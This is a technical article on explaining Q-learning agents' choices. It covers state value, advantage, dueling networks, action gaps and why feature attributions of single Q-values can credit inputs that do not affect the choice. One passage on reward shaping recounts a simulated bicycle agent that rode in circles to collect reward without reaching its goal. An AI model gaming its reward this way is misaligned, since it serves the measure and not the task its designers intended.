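# Explaining the choices of Q-learning agents: state value, advantage and feature attribution

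## Background: Q-learning agents and feature attribution

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. One of its simplest and most popular algorithms is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. A Q-learning agent computes a score for each available action and takes the one with the highest score. In a complicated task, such as playing a video game from the screen image, a neural network computes the scores, and nobody can tell from the network's weights why one action scored highest.

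Explainable reinforcement learning studies how to explain such choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain: an agent's overall behaviour, one stretch of its behaviour, or a single action in a single situation. Some methods for explaining single actions come from feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a chosen output. Researchers first applied many of these methods to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. An agent's scores for actions differ in kind from a classifier's scores for categories, and this affects what an attribution means.

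### States, returns and values

A small game is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A counter starts on square 3 in a row of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. At each step, the agent moves the counter one square left or right. Reaching square 1 earns 2 points, reaching square 5 earns 10, and either one ends the game. A lamp is on at the start of half the games. If it is on, the first move earns 5 extra points in either direction, and the lamp then stays off for the rest of the game.

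The *state*, s, is the situation the agent is in: here, the counter's square and whether the lamp is on. The *action*, a, is left or right. The *reward*, r, is the number of points a move earns, which for most moves in this game is zero. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and the lamp off, an agent that moves right twice from square 3 receives rewards of 0 and then 10, so its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

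A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) gives the two standard measures of how well a policy does. The *state value*, V(s), is the average return the agent gets from state s when it follows its policy. The *action value* or *Q-value*, Q(s,a), is the average return it gets after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Both are averages because many games involve chance.

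A Q-value describes an action together with everything the agent will do afterwards. For example, if the policy is always to go left, moving right from square 3 has a Q-value of only about 1.46, because the agent will turn round at once and walk back to the 2-point prize. Moving left is worth 1.8. Under the best possible policy, moving right from square 3 is worth 9.

For the best policy, with the lamp off, the values are these:

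| Square | Q-value of left | Q-value of right | State value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 10 | 10 |

The last column is always the larger of the two before it, since the best policy takes the better action. Moving left on square 3 is a mistake but still scores 7.29, because the agent can turn back and reach the 10 points two moves late. Most of the score for either action comes from those 10 points, which the agent can reach either way. An action's *advantage* is its value minus the state value. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) introduced a network that estimates advantage separately from state value.

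### The Q-learning update

The agent does not know the table at the start, and it does not know the rules of the game either. Q-learning fills in the table from experience. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state s′. The expression r + γ max Q(s′,a′) is the *target*, the reward the agent has just received plus the discounted value of the next action it currently estimates to be best. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target.

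Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The first time the agent steps right from square 4, it earns 10 and the game ends. There is no next state whose value could be added, so the target is 10 and the estimate for that move goes from 0 to 5. Later the agent steps right from square 3. It earns nothing, but it lands on a square whose best estimate is now 5, so the target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the estimate for that move goes from 0 to 2.25. The effect of the prize spreads backwards through the table one square at a time.

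*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proves that the estimated Q-values converge to those of the best policy. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, each state and action has a separate table entry, and every action is tried infinitely often in every state. Once the values are right, the agent can act without a model of the game by always taking the action with the highest Q-value. An agent that does this is called a *greedy agent*.

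A purely greedy agent might never discover the 10 points during learning, so agents usually pick a random action some small fraction of the time. Q-learning still works well with these random actions because its target uses the estimated value of the best next action, regardless of which action the agent actually takes next.

### Deep Q-networks

A table works for five squares and a lamp, but not for a video game, where the agent will hardly ever meet exactly the same screen twice. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images. They trained this deep Q-network, or DQN, on seven Atari games. It beat earlier learning methods on six of them and a human expert on three.

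The input to a DQN is the last four frames of the game, since one still frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale and shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, so the four frames together contain 28,224 numbers. Two layers of image filters and a layer of 256 units process these numbers. The final layer outputs a Q-value for each valid action, and there are between 4 and 18 valid actions depending on the game. One pass through the network therefore scores every action, and the greedy choice is the action with the largest Q-value.

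Training uses the same target as before. Each step shifts the network's weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between the target and the output for the action taken. The difference is squared so that the output tends towards an expected return, because, as François-Lavet and colleagues explain, the number that minimises the squared difference is the average of the target.

In practice the forecast is rough, because the targets come from the network's own estimates and so move as the network learns. Taking a maximum over noisy estimates also tends to push the Q-values too high. François-Lavet and colleagues describe one remedy from the later, 2015 version of DQN, which computes targets with an older copy of the network that it updates only occasionally.

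The forecast may not be in points, either, so anyone explaining a Q-value has to know which rewards it is based on. Mnih and colleagues counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1 during training, so that they could use the same learning parameters for all seven games. They noted that this kept their agent from telling large rewards from small ones. In the five-square game, both prizes would count as 1, and with the lamp off an agent on square 3 would have no reason to prefer the 10 points to the 2.

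### Forecasts and class scores

An image classifier outputs one number per class, just as a Q-learning agent outputs one per action, and in both cases the program picks the largest. Because of this similarity, explanation methods for classifiers can seem to apply directly to Q-learning agents.

The classifier's numbers, however, compete. A function called softmax usually turns the class scores S into probabilities:

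P(class c) = exp(S_c) / sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k

The probabilities add up to 1, so one class's probability can rise only if others fall. Adding 5 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. A classifier that learns from labels through these probabilities therefore gets no signal about the common level of its scores.

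The overall level of the Q-values matters in training. On square 3, the Q-values for left and right are 7.29 and 9 with the lamp off, and 12.29 and 14 with it on. The increase of 5 in both is correct. A network that ignored the lamp would predict the wrong return on first moves, and the squared loss would penalise that error even though the lamp never changes which move is best.

The predicted values of real agents move in the same way. Mnih and colleagues plotted their network's predicted value over 30 frames of Seaquest, a submarine game. The value jumped when an enemy appeared on the left of the screen, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back to roughly where it began once the enemy had gone. The curve is good evidence that the network had learned to predict points. But it shows only the value of the best action, so a viewer cannot see how much better firing was than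 steering away.

### Gradients and removal

There are two basic ways to attribute an output to parts of the input. One is to compute the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a part of the input changes very slightly. The other is to remove something from the input and measure how much the output changes.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, describe gradient-based feature attribution for images. If a class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is more complicated, but near any particular image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels at that image. A single backward pass through the network computes all of them. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative across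 the colour channels at each pixel and displayed the results as an image, called a *saliency map*.

They also tried using the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge. The error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose system had trained on object locations. That is respectable for a network that had learned only from labels, and it suggests that the gradients fall on the object much of the time. However, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes raw pixel maps as noisy, and taking absolute values hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

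A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. Suppose a network's forecast depends only on whether the lamp is more than half bright. At full brightness the gradient is zero, because dimming the lamp slightly changes nothing, yet switching it off would cut the forecast by 5.

Removing features detects cases like this one. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early version by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, in which a grey patch covers one part of the image after another while the experimenter tracks the probability of the correct class. If the probability drops, the covered region mattered. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found 26 existing methods that remove features, and showed that they differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they combine the measurements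 into one score per feature.

Removing an input means replacing it with another value, because a network with 28,224 inputs always needs 28,224 numbers. The input's score depends on the replacement. For example, when the lamp is on and the counter is on square 3, the Q-value of moving right is 14. Replacing "on" with "off" lowers the Q-value to 9, so the lamp gets a score of 5. Replacing "on" with the lamp's average value over the starts of many games, half of them with the lamp on, lowers the Q-value to 11.5, so the lamp gets a score of 2.5. Both scores are correct, because they compare the present state with different alternatives.

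Covert and colleagues list many more replacements, including zeros, grey pixels, blurring, and content that a second model generates to fit the surroundings. Each has drawbacks. Blurring leaves large shapes, such as mountains, visible. Replacing the square number with zero would put the counter on a square that does not exist. Drawing the square at random from past play would sometimes combine a lit lamp with square 4, which never happens in the game, and the network's output for a state it was never trained on could be anything.

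Covert and colleagues argue for averaging only over values that are plausible given the remaining features, which they say is the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability. This average is hard to compute and can give surprising answers. For example, a lit lamp already implies that the counter is on square 3, so removing the square number would change nothing and the counter's position would get no credit.

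Gradients avoid the replacement problem, but both procedures need an *attribution target*, the number whose dependence on the input we want to explain. Simonyan and colleagues had to choose a target when they generated images to show what a network had learned about a class. They maximised the raw class score rather than the softmax probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted to focus only on the class in question.

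With a DQN, the target of the attribution can be the Q-value of the chosen action, the state value, the difference between two Q-values, or a probability computed from all the Q-values, among others. The result can depend entirely on this choice. For example, switching the lamp off changes the Q-value of moving right by 5 points, but the lamp scores zero if the target is the difference between the Q-values of right and left.

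A person who asks why the agent moved right wants the reason for a choice. The network's output is a forecast of return.

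## How an action value splits into state value and advantage

An action's advantage is the part of its Q-value that bears on the choice:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Under the best policy, on square 3 with the lamp off, moving right has an advantage of 9 − 9 = 0 and moving left has an advantage of 7.29 − 9 = −1.71. Turning the lamp on changes V but not the advantages.

Advantages depend on the policy, as Q-values do. An agent that always moves left has an expected return of only 1.62 from square 4, because it will walk all the way to the 2-point prize. Moving right would earn 10 at once, so for this agent the advantage of moving right is +8.38. A positive advantage means the agent would do better by switching to that action.

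The state value is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. If π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, then

V(s) = sum over a of π(a|s) Q(s,a)

Subtracting V(s) from every Q-value lowers this weighted average from V(s) to zero. The advantages of any policy, weighted in this way, therefore average to zero in every state.

A greedy agent's state value is its highest Q-value, V(s) = max Q(s,a), so the action it chooses has an advantage of zero. Every other action has a negative advantage, or zero if it ties for best. For a real agent, these values and advantages are estimates. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Increasing the Action Gap* that a greedy policy's true Q-values match the estimates it is based on only if those estimates are the Q-values of the best policy.

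### Max and mean baselines

Someone who has only the Q-values, and wants to split them into two parts, has many ways to do it. Let c(s) be any number that depends on the state but not on the action. Then

Q(s,a) = [V(s) + c(s)] + [A(s,a) − c(s)]

and the c(s) cancels. On square 3, a V of 9 with advantages of −1.71 and 0 gives the right Q-values, but so does a V of 100 with "advantages" of −92.71 and −91. To get a single answer, we need a rule for the baseline, the number to subtract from every Q-value in a state.

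Two common rules are to subtract the highest Q-value (the *max baseline*) or the plain average over actions (the *mean baseline*). Suppose the game has a third action, "stay", which uses up a step and leaves the counter where it is. On square 3 with the lamp off, staying is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The two baselines then give these results:

| Square 3 | Q-value | Advantage, max baseline | Advantage, mean baseline |
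|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 7.29 | −1.71 | −0.84 |
| Stay | 8.1 | −0.9 | −0.03 |
| Right | 9 | 0 | +0.87 |
| Baseline | | 9 | 8.13 |

With the max baseline, "value" means the return the agent expects if it acts greedily from now on, which is the state value of a greedy agent. With the mean baseline, it means the return the agent would expect if it picked its next action uniformly at random, which a greedy agent never does, and acted greedily after that.

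The mean also depends on actions that the agent would never take. Suppose we add a fourth button that quits the game for no points. The max baseline stays at 9, but the mean drops to 6.10, and moving left now has an advantage of +1.19 over the mean even though it is still a mistake. Under the mean baseline, a positive advantage only means that an action is better than average. Both baselines give the same ranking of the actions and the same distances between them. For example, right is 1.71 better than left in both columns of the table.

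### Advantage updating

Learning the two parts separately goes back to *Advantage Updating* (Baird, 1993), a technical report on controllers that act many times a second. One wrong action that lasts a hundredth of a second hardly changes the return, so the Q-values of all the actions in a state are nearly equal, while the Q-values of different states can be far apart.

We can see the effect in the five-square game by dividing each square into ten smaller ones and each time step into ten shorter ones. The state value in the middle of the board changes little, from 9 to about 8.2. But a single step to the left now loses only 0.17 instead of 1.71, because the agent can undo it quickly. This loss would keep shrinking towards zero if the steps became shorter still. Baird noted that in continuous time the Q-values contain no information about the policy. Long before the steps get that short, a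 small error in the estimates is enough to give the wrong action the highest Q-value.

Baird's algorithm stores a state value for each state and an advantage for each state and action, and it defines the advantage as

A(s,a) = [Q(s,a) − max Q(s,a′)] / Δt

where Δt is the length of a time step. This is the max baseline with a change of scale. In the finely divided game, the step to the left costs 0.17 and Δt is 0.1, so its advantage is about −1.7 again. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general rule: differences between Q-values shrink in proportion to the time step, and differences between Baird's advantages do not.

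The split is not unique, so Baird's algorithm has one kind of update that learns from experience and another that shifts the advantages in a state until the highest is zero. Without the second kind, a large constant could build up in the advantages of some states. The agent could still pick the right action, but a function approximator such as a neural network might have trouble representing those advantages. Baird also mentioned using the value of one fixed reference action in each state as the baseline, but thought the best action was generally the better choice.

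Baird compared advantage updating with Q-learning on a simple control problem, moving a point along a line to zero without going too fast. With a time step of 1, Q-learning needed 382 learning steps to learn the policy to three decimal places, and advantage updating needed 196. With a time step of 0.0001, Q-learning needed 96,764 and advantage updating needed 216. At the shortest time step for which Baird could run Q-learning to the end, it needed almost 35 million learning steps, while advantage updating still needed 216. Baird had tuned the learning rate more carefully for Q-learning, so the comparison did not favour the new method. However, both learners used formulas of the same form as the true solution, which a neural network for a video game cannot do. Harmon, Baird and Klopf (1994), in *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, found the same pattern on a harder problem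 with two opposing players. Advantage updating converged whatever the time step, but Q-learning failed to converge as the time step became small.

### The dueling network

Wang and colleagues built the split into a deep Q-network (DQN). Their dueling network starts with three layers of the same kind of image filters as a DQN. After these shared layers, it divides into two streams, each with its own layer of 512 units. The value stream outputs a single number, V(s), and the advantage stream outputs one number per action, A(s,a). A last layer combines them into Q-values. The network has the same inputs and outputs as an ordinary DQN, so the same algorithms can train it.

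There are no separate training targets for V and A. The error in the Q-value is the only training signal, and it reaches both streams through the last layer. If that layer simply added V(s) to A(s,a), the streams could divide the Q-value between them in any way at all, and the output of the value stream could be far from the state value. Wang and colleagues report that plain addition also performed poorly in practice. They proposed two other formulas:

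Max version: Q(s,a) = V(s) + [A(s,a) − max A(s,a′)]

Mean version: Q(s,a) = V(s) + [A(s,a) − average of A(s,a′)]

In the max version, the bracketed term is zero for the best action, so V(s) equals the highest Q-value, which is the state value of a greedy agent. Baird's report already contains the same expression, apart from the time step.

In the mean version, the bracketed term averages to zero over the actions, so V(s) equals the average Q-value. Even a perfectly trained network's value stream would output 8.13 on square 3 instead of 9. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that V and A lose their original meaning here because they are off by a constant. This constant is the same for all actions in one state but differs between states. On square 2, where the Q-values of left, stay and right are 2, 7.29 and 8.1, the average is 5.80, which is 2.30 below the highest. On square 3 the shortfall is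 only 0.87. Someone comparing the two squares by the value stream would think square 3 was better by 2.33, when the true difference is 0.9. Most of the apparent difference comes from the low Q-value of moving left on square 2, which the agent would never do.

They still used the mean version in every experiment because it made training more stable. In the max version, the other outputs have to offset any change in the best action's advantage in full. In the mean version, they only have to change as fast as the average, which moves more slowly. They also tried replacing the maximum with a softmax, which did about as well as the mean. The choice does not affect how the agent plays, since each formula subtracts the same number from every action's advantage.

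*An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values* (Daley, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) describes the mean advantage as a rough approximation of the policy-weighted average advantage, which should be zero. The two are equal if the policy takes all actions equally often, but a trained agent's policy is usually very far from that.

Neither formula determines the advantage stream's raw outputs, before the subtraction. If all of its outputs in some state are 50 too high, the maximum and the average are also 50 too high, so the terms in brackets, the Q-values and the training error are unchanged. Training therefore does not correct the offset. Daley and colleagues worked out the updates for a version of the algorithm that uses tables instead of a network, and showed that the average of the stored advantages in a state never changes, so it stays at zero if it starts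 there. In a network, though, the states share weights, so an update for one screen can shift the offset on another. Anyone who inspects this stream directly, for example to draw saliency maps like those Wang and colleagues made for the driving game Enduro, should subtract the average or the maximum first.

### What the split does for learning

The table version shows how the split can speed up learning. Suppose that all estimates start at zero, the learning rate is 0.3, and the agent steps right from square 4 and earns 10. The error is 10, so V for that square rises by 3. The advantage of moving right also rises by 3, and then all three advantages fall by 1 to keep their average at zero. The new Q-values are 5 for right and 2 for each of the other two actions. Ordinary Q-learning would have left the other two at zero. Here they rise because most of the increase for moving right came from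 V, which measures how good it is to be in square 4 and is shared by all three actions. This brings them closer to their true values of 8.1 and 9.

Wang and colleagues tested this in a simulated corridor with a vertical section of 10 positions, a horizontal one of 50 and another vertical one of 10. The largest reward was at the far end. The actions were up, down, left, right and "do nothing", and they made versions with 10 and 20 actions by adding copies of "do nothing". The networks had to estimate the Q-values of a fixed policy rather than find a good one. That policy took the best action 99.9% of the time and a random action otherwise. The corridor was small enough that they could calculate the true Q-values and measure each network's squared error exactly.

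With 5 actions, the dueling network learned about as fast as an ordinary network, but it was faster with 10 and 20, and its lead grew with the number of actions. The extra actions were exact duplicates, which is the best possible case for applying what the network learns about one action to the others. The experiment measured errors only in the Q-values, so it is no evidence that the value stream by itself was accurate.

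The results on full games are less consistent. The dueling network beat an ordinary network of similar size on 43 of 57 Atari games, including 26 of the 30 games with 18 actions. Daley and colleagues later compared DQN with its dueling version on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 30 training runs per game, and neither was clearly better overall.

Daley and colleagues also tested a method with a different baseline, which beat the other two in all five games. It adds V and A without subtracting anything, and uses a penalty to keep both small. In the table version, this makes V equal to the sum of the advantages. On square 3, with three actions, V would be 6.10 and the advantages of left, stay and right would be 1.19, 2.00 and 2.90. All three advantages are positive, and V is not the expected return of any sensible policy. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) removed the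 value stream in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*. Their last layer adds a multiple of the average output to every output, so all the actions still share part of each update. This improved DQN's overall results on the 57 Atari games. The gain in learning therefore seems to come from sharing updates across actions, which a network can do without containing an estimate of state value.

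### The action gap

The *action gap* is the difference between the best and second-best Q-values in a state. With the max baseline, the best action has an advantage of zero, so the gap is the absolute value of the second-best action's advantage. On square 3 with three actions, the gap is 0.9, a tenth of the state value.

In video games, the gap between the Q-values of the chosen action and the runner-up can be much smaller. Wang and colleagues measured it in Seaquest for an agent trained with Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces the overestimation of Q-values. Across the states the agent visited, the gap averaged about 0.04 and the state value about 15, so the gap was on average less than 0.3% of the Q-value. An error of 0.05 in one Q-value would barely affect the predicted return but could change which action the agent chooses.

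The gap measures how much the agent loses by making a single mistake. As Bellemare and colleagues explain, the Q-value of a bad action assumes that the agent takes it once and then goes back to the best policy. In a fast game the agent can usually recover from one mistake, so the gap can be small even when it matters how the agent plays. An agent that moves left once from square 3 loses 1.71, but one that always moved left would get 1.8 instead of 9.

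Small gaps between action values make the greedy action easy to change. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, compared the greedy actions of Atari agents before and after a single network update. For Double DQN, the greedy action changed in about 9% of states. When they asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000. The changes continued late in training, at about 5% of states per update, even when the agent's scores had stopped improving.

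Wang and colleagues argued that a separate advantage stream makes an agent robust to this kind of noise. But one of the agents that Schaul and colleagues studied had a dueling network, and its greedy action still changed in about 6% of states per update, so the dueling network did not solve the problem. It is unclear from the figures how much the network helped, because that agent also differed from the other in many other ways, including its memory and the size of its training batches.

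Widening the gaps had a clearer effect. When Schaul and colleagues tried advantage learning, a successor to Baird's algorithm that lowers the values of all actions except the best, the changes became much less frequent. Bellemare and colleagues had proved that this method still finds the best policy when the Q-values are stored in a table. But the lowered Q-values are no longer forecasts of return, so the advantages in an agent trained this way overstate how much return a mistake would lose.

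### Splitting the outputs of an ordinary DQN

The split can be computed from an ordinary DQN, without a dueling network. The network's highest output for a screen is the state value, and subtracting it from every output gives the advantages. Doing the same with a dueling network's final Q-values avoids the shortfall in the value stream and the arbitrary offset in the advantage stream.

The mean baseline is as easy to compute as the max baseline. Lee (2026), in *Spectral Analysis of Dueling Q-Learning*, treats it as a projection that splits the Q-values into a part that is the same for every action in a state and a part that averages to zero over the actions. Lee calls these parts V and A, but warns that they are not the usual state value and advantage, which depend on a policy. For a greedy agent, the max baseline gives the agent's estimates of the usual state value and advantage.

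These estimates contain whatever errors the network makes. If all the Q-values in a state are 3 points too high, the state value is 3 points too high and the advantages are still correct. If only one action's Q-value is too high, its advantage is wrong, and the agent may choose that action.

For a comparison of two particular actions, the choice of baseline makes no difference. The *contrast* between actions a and b is the difference between their Q-values, and any baseline cancels out of it:

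Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = A(s,a) − A(s,b)

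## Why attributing a Q-value can miss the reason for a choice

A greedy agent changes its action only when some Q-values change relative to others. A feature that raises or lowers all of them by the same amount does not affect the choice. An attribution of one Q-value includes this shared effect, so it can give most of the credit to a feature that played no part in the choice.

### A driving agent with two features

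Suppose a driving agent can move left, stay in its lane or move right. It has two input features, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The feature g stands for fuel in the tank, and c for a car ahead in the same lane. The Q-values are:

Q(left) = 10g

Q(stay) = 10g − 4c + 1

Q(right) = 10g + 0.5

Fuel adds 10 to every action, because the agent needs it to get anywhere at all. The car ahead takes 4 off staying and nothing off the other two actions. At the moment both features are present. We can remove each of them in turn by setting it to 0:

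| Input | Left | Stay | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel and car ahead | 10 | 7 | 10.5 | Right |
| Fuel removed | 0 | −3 | 0.5 | Right |
| Car removed | 10 | 11 | 10.5 | Stay |

The agent moves right because of the car ahead. Without the car, the agent would stay in its lane. The fuel does not affect the choice.

Suppose we score each feature by how much the Q-value of the chosen action drops when we remove that feature. Removing the fuel cuts Q(right) from 10.5 to 0.5, so the fuel scores 10. Removing the car leaves Q(right) at 10.5, so the car scores 0. Both scores are correct for the return the agent expects from moving right, but the agent's reason for moving right is the car, not the fuel. Any other method that gives an unused input a score of zero will also miss the car, because c does not appear in the formula for Q(right).

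### The same problem in other games

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case in chess. The chess program Stockfish, playing white, moves a bishop to b6, trapping black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing the queen changes the values of all of white's moves by about the same amount, as removing the fuel does in the driving example. Two earlier types of saliency map, one based on changes in the move's Q-value and the other on changes in the state value, therefore highlight white's queen.

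In Pac-Man, the screen shows the points scored so far, but a player doesn't need to know the score to pick the right move. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2022) notes that the score is a good indicator of the state value, and that most of the saliency methods tested often highlighted it.

In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Chen, Wang and colleagues attributed the Q-value of going west in Pac-Man. Some food and ghosts many steps away from the agent got very high scores. This is less strange given that a Q-value includes rewards many steps ahead, so distant food can raise the Q-values of several moves at once. Chen and colleagues gave distant features less weight, but distance is only a rough guide to whether a feature affects the choice. The fuel is inside the car and still doesn't affect the choice, while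 a ghost at the far end of a corridor may be the reason for not entering it.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek describe two small games in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023). In the first, an agent crosses a grid on which going north is always best. Going north is worth 8 from either square in the row further from the goal and 9 from either square in the nearer row. If the agent's position is unknown, the best prediction of this value is the average, 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the further row lowers the prediction to 8, so the row gets a score of −0.5, even though the agent would go north from either row.

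The second game is tic-tac-toe. The agent and its opponent both play perfectly, so every game is a draw, worth 0. The state value is therefore 0 in every position the agent meets, and attributing it gives every square a score of zero, even the two squares with the opponent's marks that force the agent to block. This is the opposite of the error in the grid, where the attribution gave credit to a feature that did not matter.

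### Changing the attribution target

We can repeat the removals in the driving example with other targets. Each score is the target's value with both features present minus its value after the removal:

| Target | Both present | Fuel removed | Car removed | Score of fuel | Score of car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(right) | 10.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 10 | 0 |
| State value (highest Q) | 10.5 | 0.5 | 11 | 10 | −0.5 |
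| Average Q | 9.17 | −0.83 | 10.5 | 10 | −1.33 |
| Advantage of right, max baseline | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Advantage of right, mean baseline | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Q(right) − Q(stay) | 3.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Q(right) − Q(left) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The fuel scores 10 for the first three targets, which include the overall level of the Q-values, and 0 for the rest.

The car affects both parts of Q(right), but the effects cancel. With the max baseline, the car lowers the state value by 0.5, because without it the agent could stay in its lane and get 11. It also raises the advantage of moving right by 0.5, because without it moving right would be worth 0.5 less than staying. The Q-value is the sum of the two parts, so the car's score for Q(right) is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. With the mean baseline, the effects are −1.33 and +1.33, which also cancel.

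Scores add up in this way for gradients, removal and Shapley values alike:

score for Q(s,a) = score for the baseline + score for the advantage

An attribution of the Q-value gives each feature one score, the sum of its effects on the state value and the advantage. A feature may score zero because it affects neither or because its two effects are large and cancel out. A score of 10 may come entirely from the feature's effect on the state value.

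The state value is often far larger than the advantages. For the Seaquest agent that Wang and colleagues measured, the gap between the Q-values of the two best actions averaged less than 0.3% of the Q-value, so even a small error in attributing the chosen action's Q-value could exceed that gap.

### What the gradient of the chosen action shows

With gradients, the overlap between the chosen action's Q-value and the state value is complete. Let a* be the action the agent chooses, and suppose no other action ties with it. A neural network's outputs change continuously with its input, so a small enough change in the input cannot close the gap between a* and the next-best action. For every input close enough to the present one, a* is still the best action and the greedy agent's state value is still its Q-value:

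V(s) = max Q(s,a) = Q(s,a*)

Two functions that are equal everywhere near a point have the same gradient at that point (where the gradient exists), so

gradient of Q(s,a*) = gradient of V(s)

The max-baseline advantage of the chosen action, Q(s,a*) − V(s), is zero for all of these inputs, so its gradient is also zero.

When an agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value, that Q-value equals the state value. A gradient saliency map of the chosen action's Q-value is therefore identical to a map of the state value, and a gradient map of its max-baseline advantage is blank because that advantage is always zero. Anyone who draws a gradient map of the chosen action from a dueling network's advantage stream should therefore first subtract the average rather than the maximum.

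We can check this on the driving agent by letting c vary from 0 to 1, perhaps as a measure of how close the car ahead is. With fuel in the tank, staying is worth 11 − 4c and moving right is worth 10.5, so the two tie at c = 0.125. When c is larger, the agent moves right, and both Q(right) and the state value have zero gradient with respect to c. This includes the agent's current state, where c = 1.

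Some other targets do have nonzero gradients with respect to the car. At c = 1, the gradient is 4 for the contrast between right and stay, and 1.33 for the mean-baseline advantage of moving right.

The identity does not hold for removal, because removing a feature can change the input enough to take it past a tie. As c rises from 0 to 0.125, the state value falls from 11 to 10.5, and then it stays flat. Comparing the state values at the two ends of c's range gives the car a score of −0.5, as in the table, while Q(right) does not change.

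### Shifts common to all actions

Suppose we add the same amount b(s) to every Q-value in a state, where b can be any function of the input. The agent's choices stay the same, because b(s) cancels out of the contrast between any two actions. This holds for every input, including one with a feature removed or a pixel changed slightly, so attributions of the contrast also stay the same, whether they come from removal, gradients or Shapley values. So do attributions of the max-baseline and mean-baseline advantages, because the baseline also rises by b(s). But the attribution of each single Q-value changes by the attribution of b(s), which could be anything.

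Srinivas and Fleuret made the same point about classifiers in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020). Adding any single function of the image to all the class scores changes the gradient of every score but leaves the probabilities and the training loss the same. They concluded that the gradients of individual class scores may reveal little about how a classifier tells classes apart. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering a network so that the heatmaps for its raw class scores change radically while its predictions and the heatmaps for its probabilities stay the same.

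One objection to this argument is that a Q-learning agent's Q-values, unlike a classifier's scores, are forecasts of return, so their common level can be right or wrong. If we shift correct Q-values, they stay correct only if we also change the rewards.

### Same policy, different rewards

People who train agents sometimes add extra rewards to guide them. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can go wrong. The slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The experimenters rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the starting point.

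Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and add this reward to every move from s to s′:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that moves to a state with a higher potential gains points, and it has to give them back when it returns. Over a whole game that starts in state s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

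[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and we set the potential to zero when the game ends. The total depends only on where the agent starts, so every action in a state loses the same amount:

new Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The state value falls by Φ(s) too, and the advantages, the contrasts and the best policy do not change.

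In the five-square game, for instance, we could set the potential to 5 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. The first move of a game with the lamp on then gets an extra reward of 0 − 5 = −5, which cancels the 5-point bonus. In this shaped game, moving right from square 3 is worth 9 whether the lamp is on or off. An attribution of that Q-value gives the lamp a score of 5 in the original game and 0 in the shaped game, although the best policy is the same in both.

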